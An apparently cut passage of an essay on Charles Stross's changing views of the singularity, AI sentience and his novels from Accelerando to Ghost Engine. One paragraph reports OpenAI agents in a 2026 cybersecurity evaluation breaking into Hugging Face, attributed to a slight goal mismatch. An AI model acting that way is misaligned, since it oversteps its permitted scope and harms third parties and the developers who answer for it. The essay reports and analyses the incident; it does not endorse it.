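METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and described it the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Programmers from the first study now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though the uncertainty in both figures was wide enough to include a small slowdown. Many programmers had also refused to take part or held back tasks because they did not want to work without AI, which probably removed the cases where AI helped most. METR concluded that the tools were likely speeding programmers up more than they had a year earlier, so Stross's claim was already doubtful when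 he posted it.

AI companies employ programmers, so a tool that speeds up programming helps to build its own successor, even if it only follows instructions. Stross's 2011 essay overlooked this route to self-improvement. Experiments that measure time saved on programming tasks cannot settle whether a take-off follows, hard or slow, because they don't measure how quickly the models improve.

*August 2026 AI links* (2026), a collection of excerpts on the website oook.info, includes an article that quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Vinge's test was greater-than-human intelligence followed by a runaway, and Altman's statement does not show that either has arrived. But a flood of spam is not evidence against them, because the same technology can produce a great deal of spam and also help design its successor.

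### Servants without minds

In "On the non-use of AI in my writing process", which was online by 1 August 2026, Stross sees no reason to think LLMs are sentient. He argues that they associate words but have no body and no way to connect those words to things in the world. People see a mind there because they evolved to infer causes with intentions. Someone who finds lion droppings near a deserted watering hole does well to assume there are lions. The same habit makes readers expect a person behind any text, as Joseph Weizenbaum found in the 1960s with his simple chatbot ELIZA.

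Stross makes this case without a ChatGPT account. In a post quoted by Boucher, a blogger who thinks science fiction writers should be investigating these systems, he refuses to open one because he expects hackers to steal the user database and because being seen to use ChatGPT could ruin a novelist's career. That doesn't make him wrong about sentience, and a system's success at programming or research doesn't show that it feels anything. His claim that LLMs cannot connect words with the world is harder to defend now that agents built on them, though they still have no bodies, run commands on real computers, observe the results and adjust.

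The 2011 essay also assumed that a machine without a will of its own would serve its owner. Bill Garthright, a blogger, questioned this within days after the essay appeared. His *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011) asked what would happen when the computer's idea of its owner's needs differed from the owner's. He wrote that his hand may jerk back from a hot stove without waiting for instructions, but it doesn't usually decide what is best for him.

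Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent can do this if its goal differs slightly from what its developers wanted, even if it is neither lazy nor ambitious. These agents fit neither of the cases Stross had considered, a machine with a troublesome human personality and a machine that obeys.

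An essay excerpted in *August 2026 AI links* argues that when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, there was no malice or mind behind the attack, only a vast number of blind attempts at machine speed. Stross could accept that and keep his view of sentience. But he also wrote in 2011 that people would be "only at risk of disaster if we harbour self-destructive impulses", and the break-in didn't require anyone at OpenAI to have such an impulse.

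## Accelerando without a sequel, and space opera without a singularity

In 2005, Stross already expected *Accelerando* to be his only book about a singularity, so he had more or less given up writing about one six years before he argued against it. The novel didn't have the Eschaton series' problems with time travel, and it won the Locus Award for best science fiction novel, so a lack of interest from readers is unlikely to explain why he stopped there.

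The closest thing to a stated reason for not returning to Accelerando's setting is an undated remark quoted on the fan wiki All The Tropes. Stross first wanted to use the setting for other novels, but decided it was "too cluttered/unpredictable". This is a complaint about how well the setting suits stories, and he could have made it even if he thought a singularity was certain.

He probably meant that the novel's solar system is crowded with minds. At the novel's midpoint there are ten billion people, each with a billion software agents. A little later, the shells of computers around the sun can support a billion civilisations and contain minds at least a trillion times as complex as humanity. An author who returned to that solar system would have to decide what those minds were doing, which is the difficulty Vinge described in 1993.

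### Whether *Glasshouse* is a sequel

In 2003 Stross told Lebkowsky's forum that *Glasshouse* shares *Accelerando*'s universe, and Publishers Weekly said the same in its review of the novel. But the remark about clutter also calls *Glasshouse* a stand-alone. That remark describes a plan he had dropped, so it probably came after the 2003 statement and revises it.

*Glasshouse* did not begin as a continuation of *Accelerando*. Stross told *Science Fiction Weekly* in September 2003 that he had the idea in a pub on 23 March that year and wrote the first draft in three weeks of twelve-hour days. *Asimov's* had not yet printed the last third of *Accelerando*. He had been reading about the Stanford prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners, and he wondered what would happen if someone ran it with gender roles instead. He also wanted to write something in the style of John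 Varley, whose characters change bodies and sexes easily.

The resulting book, *Glasshouse*, takes place in the 27th century, among people who live in habitats around brown dwarfs (dim objects too small to become stars) and step between them through wormholes. The refugees at the end of *Accelerando* are building a similar society. But a computer worm called Curious Yellow has since spread through the machines that take travellers apart and rebuild them, deleting their memories of history. The characters call the years from about 1950 to 2040 the dark ages. Robin, the main character, has had further memories removed, and spends most of the book in a replica of those years, inside a former prison for war criminals.

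*Glasshouse* is a sequel only in that its past resembles *Accelerando*'s future. It doesn't continue the Macx family's story, and its characters have forgotten the singularity. Their amnesia removes most of the clutter, whether or not Stross invented it for that purpose.

In *Charles Stross open thread* (2009), a January discussion on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Stross said he had a proposal for a sequel to *Glasshouse*, set 140 to 200 years later, when the starship on which the characters are stranded at the end of the first book reaches its destination. He said he would not be ready to start before 2011, and the book never appeared. The proposal shows that, more than three years after *Accelerando*, he still thought the distant aftermath of a singularity could be the subject of a novel.

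### Who survives *Accelerando*

Stross has objected more and more strongly over the years to readers who find *Accelerando* cheerful. In a May 2013 blog post, "Crib Sheet: Accelerando", he wrote that it only looks like a "Panglossian techno-optimist novel". In the background most of humanity dies, and the Vile Offspring, the posthuman minds of the inner solar system, bring people back in mutilated form. Aineko, the Macx family's robot cat, is really a superintelligence that has noticed that it can easily manipulate people who think it is a furry toy.

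Some readers still saw a fairly good outcome in the novel. *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the risks of AI, recommended it as a worked example of a gradual take-off in which no single power seizes everything and something like an economy carries on. Stross disagreed in the comments. He wrote that Aineko, the book's narrator, is not benevolent, and that even the people in the last chapter are simulations it runs for its own reasons.

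The novel's news bulletins would read as techno-optimism with a few regrets if they came from the author, but they are sinister coming from a narrator who is a superintelligence that keeps humans as pets. One bulletin describes the change as the most inclusive revolution since the discovery of speech, since eight out of ten people have joined it. Another announces, "Death is abolished, life is triumphant." In the same bulletin, two billion mostly unmodified people are scrambling in the wreckage while fog-like swarms of machines remove the last traces of human civilisation from most of Europe, and the narrator remarks that these people are "mistaking acceleration for collapse".

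Stross's claim about the last chapter is harder to reconcile with the plot. In that chapter Aineko returns and offers Manfred a bargain, promising to leave the family alone for ever afterwards. If Aineko is running the whole family as a simulation, the promise is empty. A manipulative machine might well make an empty promise, but most readers will assume that the cat and the family exist separately. The claim also complicates the link to *Glasshouse*. If its society descends from those survivors, either the simulation has been running for centuries or the two books no longer share a history.

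The refugees can escape because the Vile Offspring stay close to the sun, where they can exchange data quickly. Their economy changes so fast that anyone who left would return to find everything they owned worthless, and a probe sent to another star would report to a civilisation that had transformed many times. One LessWrong reader did not believe this, arguing that even if no agent cared about anything more than a moment ahead, it could still buy a contract that the next agent would want a moment later, because a third would want it after that, and so on until the probe arrived. A chain of such contracts would give a distant star a price today, so somebody would send the probe. The original poster also doubted that the novel's reasons would hold in the real world. Stross needed the most powerful minds in the book to leave some people alone, as he had needed the Eschaton to be incurious.

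His description has become bleaker over time. In 2013 he wrote that most of humanity dies, and on LessWrong that people end up "mostly extinct". In May 2026, posting as cstross on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, he wrote that "our entire species is extinct" by the end, surviving only as simulations or memories in something arguably not alive.

Readers in that thread, *Accelerando (2005)* (eamag, 2026), disagreed about the book. One had enjoyed the futurism when young and realised on rereading it 15 or 20 years later that it was a tragedy. Another replied to Stross that the novel is optimistic whatever he intended, because disease and shortage disappear once people are simulations, and that a real dystopia would have shown the simulations to be imperfect. This is a fair objection. The mutilated resurrections partly answer it, but the family in the last chapter seem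 to be intact. Whether they count as survivors depends on whether a faithful copy of a person is that person, which an author can't settle by saying what the ending means.

### A comedy and two novels about robots

*The Rapture of the Nerds*, the 2012 novel Stross wrote with Cory Doctorow, treats the same material as farce. Michigan Public (2012) described a world in which even household items have minds of their own. Huw, who dislikes all this, welcomes jury duty because the jury can refuse to let a dangerous new technology loose on Earth. He then picks up a strange parasite that political factions would kill for, and becomes humanity's unwilling ambassador to the cloud of uploaded minds.

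*The Rapture of the Nerds* grew out of two stories Stross wrote with Doctorow, "Jury Service" and "Appeals Court", which Locus dates to 2002 and 2004. Much of its comedy is therefore as old as *Accelerando*, though its later publication date makes it look like a second thought. Stross was making fun of the singularity while he was still depicting it in other stories.

By 2008 he had also written a far future in which no singularity had happened. In *Saturn's Children*, a tribute to Robert Heinlein's late novels, humans have died out and left behind the robots they built to serve them. The robots' minds are recognisably human because their makers found no way to build a mind except by copying the human brain. They have moods, grudges and an aristocracy, and none of them has made itself superintelligent. Stross's 2011 essay suggests roughly this world if somebody did build human-like machines,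 though he wrote the novel first.

*Neptune's Brood* (2013) takes place in the same universe some thousands of years later. Stross told Locus in December 2011 that faster-than-light starships were about as credible as dragons, and that he was planning a "mundane SF space opera". Mundane SF is a movement of writers who avoid such improbable devices. Without fast ships, a colony takes centuries to found and costs a fortune, so it starts deep in debt. A bank in another star system must countersign interstellar money, and the countersignatures travel by laser, so the money moves at no more than a third of the speed of light. Strange Horizons pointed out that this society is grim, since nearly all the wealth and power have gone to whoever controls the finance.

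The characters in *Neptune's Brood* can travel between stars by sending their minds by laser and waking up in new bodies. Stross had argued two years earlier that uploaded minds were unlikely to flourish, but he kept using copied minds in his fiction because the plot needed them.

### *Ghost Engine* and *Starter Pack*

In *The Regicide Report*, a January 2026 blog post named after his latest novel, Stross (2026) wrote that he was working on the final draft of *Starter Pack* and planning yet another rewrite of *Ghost Engine*. He told readers not to expect publication before 2027.

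He had begun *Ghost Engine* in 2015 and paused it on 1 April 2025, with about 20,000 words left to rewrite, because he thought an idea from its first sentence needed its own book. That book was *Starter Pack*, about a set of heists in a decaying galactic empire. It was a homage to Harry Harrison's *The Stainless Steel Rat*, whose hero is a likeable interstellar thief. He wrote it without a contract. The first draft came to 116,500 words by September 2025, when cataracts were making it hard for him to read his screen. In August he had said that the two books had no characters in common and were set thousands of years apart. But by January he planned to replace the protagonists of *Ghost Engine* with the thieves from *Starter Pack*.

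In November 2025 Stross said the shared setting has no general AI, no superintelligence, no uploading of minds to anything non-biological and "above all no singularity". People have still spread across the stars, thanks to what he called "One Neat Magictech Trick" from *Palimpsest*, his 2009 time-travel novella.

*Saturn's Children* had already done without a singularity, so what is new is the absence of thinking machines.

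| Setting | Faster-than-light travel | Human-level AI | Copied minds | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Singularity Sky*, *Iron Sunrise* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly in the background |
| *Accelerando* | Yes, by wormhole | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it takes over |
| *Saturn's Children*, *Neptune's Brood* | No | Yes | Yes, among robots | No |
| *Ghost Engine*, *Starter Pack* | Yes | No | None in machines; "lossy" uploading in *Starter Pack* | No |

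*Ghost Engine* brings back faster-than-light travel, which Stross had compared to dragons. On LessWrong he called it a "necessary hand-wave", without which he would have "a bucket-of-crabs trapped on a single planet" instead of a space opera. He keeps it because the story needs it, though he thinks it unlikely, and he leaves out the singularity because the book is about people who are still waiting for one.

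Stross told AFP that the far-future characters in *Ghost Engine* have religions based on TESCREAL and fight holy wars over who will set the rules in an upload heaven that nobody has built. "What if there is not a singularity but everybody believes in it?" he asked. In August 2025 he described the book on his blog as "putting the boot in on the embryonic TESCREAL religion" and on the "half-baked" singularitarianism that he had explored in *Accelerando*. He is criticizing the ideas more than the earlier novel, which he has always maintained was a warning. The technology that works and ruins everyone in *Accelerando* never arrives in *Ghost Engine*, though people still kill each other over it.

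On LessWrong, Stross gave the premise as there being no real route to superintelligence, or at least none that "human-grade intelligences" could find. This allows that superintelligence might be possible in principle but out of reach. The claim is weaker and more careful than the exclusion in his November list, and closer to the caution of his 2011 essay.

His account of uploading is less clear. In August he said that *Starter Pack* explores the politics of "lossy mind-uploading", which presumably means copying a mind with some of it missing. In November he excluded uploading from the setting the two books share, but only uploading to non-biological media, so the two statements are compatible if the flawed copies go into living brains. That would also fit his description of *Starter Pack* as a cross between *The Stainless Steel Rat* and isekai, a Japanese genre in which someone wakes up in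 another world, often in a new body. This is a guess, since the book is unpublished, but a faulty upload sounds like an example of what Stross raised in his second question to AFP, "What if we get half-baked versions of the tech?"

### Politics, escapism and the Torment Nexus

In November 2025, Stross attributed his change of course mostly to politics. After the 2024 American election, he found it too depressing to write more of the Laundry Files, his long series about British civil servants fighting supernatural horrors, in which an ancient evil ends up running the country. He thought people in bad times want to escape their troubles, and he could at least offer them adventures in which horrible people get mocked and the heroes can hope for a happy ending. Money was also a consideration. He had started *Ghost Engine* when everyone was assuring him that space opera would be the next big thing,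 and by September 2025 he was out of contract for the first time in about two decades, except for the book's British edition.

All this explains why he went back to space opera, but not why he left out the singularity. The most comforting space operas of his generation, Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, are about a society that superintelligences run for everyone's benefit. Stross wants *Ghost Engine* to feel like a Culture novel, and when a Hacker News reader brought up his dislike of *Accelerando*, he replied that he wants "Banksian fully automated luxury gay space communism". He doesn't object to a pleasant future full of clever machines, at least as something to wish for.

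Stross's political objection is to people trying to build the future from old science fiction. He set it out in a November 2023 talk, "We're Sorry We Created the Torment Nexus". The title comes from an internet joke in which a technology company proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus, from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, Stross said that rich men had read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map", and that they had enough money to bend reality to match. He added that science fiction writers are entertainers, not futurists.

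Some of the history in the talk is doubtful. Stross traced part of American transhumanism to Russian Cosmism, a movement that grew out of 19th-century Orthodox Christianity and whose followers hoped to raise the dead and settle space. The two movements do resemble each other, but their followers could easily have arrived at the same hopes separately. That novels gave the billionaires their plans is also hard to show. AFP mentions Elon Musk's brain-implant company and a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman wrote that people had already begun to merge with machines. Both are good evidence that such men take the ideas seriously, but companies also have obvious commercial reasons to build AI.

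On LessWrong, Stross called the whole movement "a re-implementation of Christianity" by people who had grown up with the original. Another commenter asked him how people could sensibly try to predict and prepare for the future without seeming religious. He replied that he was a sceptic, called current AI a bubble that would burst within months, and described his novel. The question deserved a better answer, because people can hold a belief in a religious spirit and still be right. The political case against the billionaires also doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is possible. If it is impossible, they are wasting a great deal of money and gathering power while they do it, and if it is possible, they are more dangerous still.

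The politics cannot account for *Accelerando*'s lack of a sequel either. A commenter on the LessWrong post had long suspected that Stross stopped writing such books partly because readers were treating the futures in them as something to build. He may well have come to feel that way, but in 2005, eighteen years before the talk, he had already said that *Accelerando* would probably be his only book of that kind.

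Readers were still treating *Accelerando* as prophecy in 2026. The Hacker News thread of 16 May began with people comparing Manfred's glasses, which send software agents to run his errands, with the AI agents they were using. One reader marvelled at a passage in which the uploaded lobsters explain that they learned to talk by growing a billion-node neural network and feeding it *Teletubbies* and *Sesame Street*. The reader thought the passage dated from 2005, but cstross corrected this to 1998 and added that "the direction things were going in was obvious in the late 90s". His warning about the extinction of the species came immediately afterwards.

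The next day *Welcome to May 17, 2026* (2026), a newsletter that treats the singularity as already under way, quoted the line about the late 1990s and left out the warning. It presented Stross as saying that the singularity in *Accelerando* had been simple extrapolation. But he was talking about "Lobsters", the first story, which is set closest to the present and before any planet is dismantled. The direction had not always seemed so obvious to him. Shortly before the novel came out, he had said that reality was falling short of "Lobsters".
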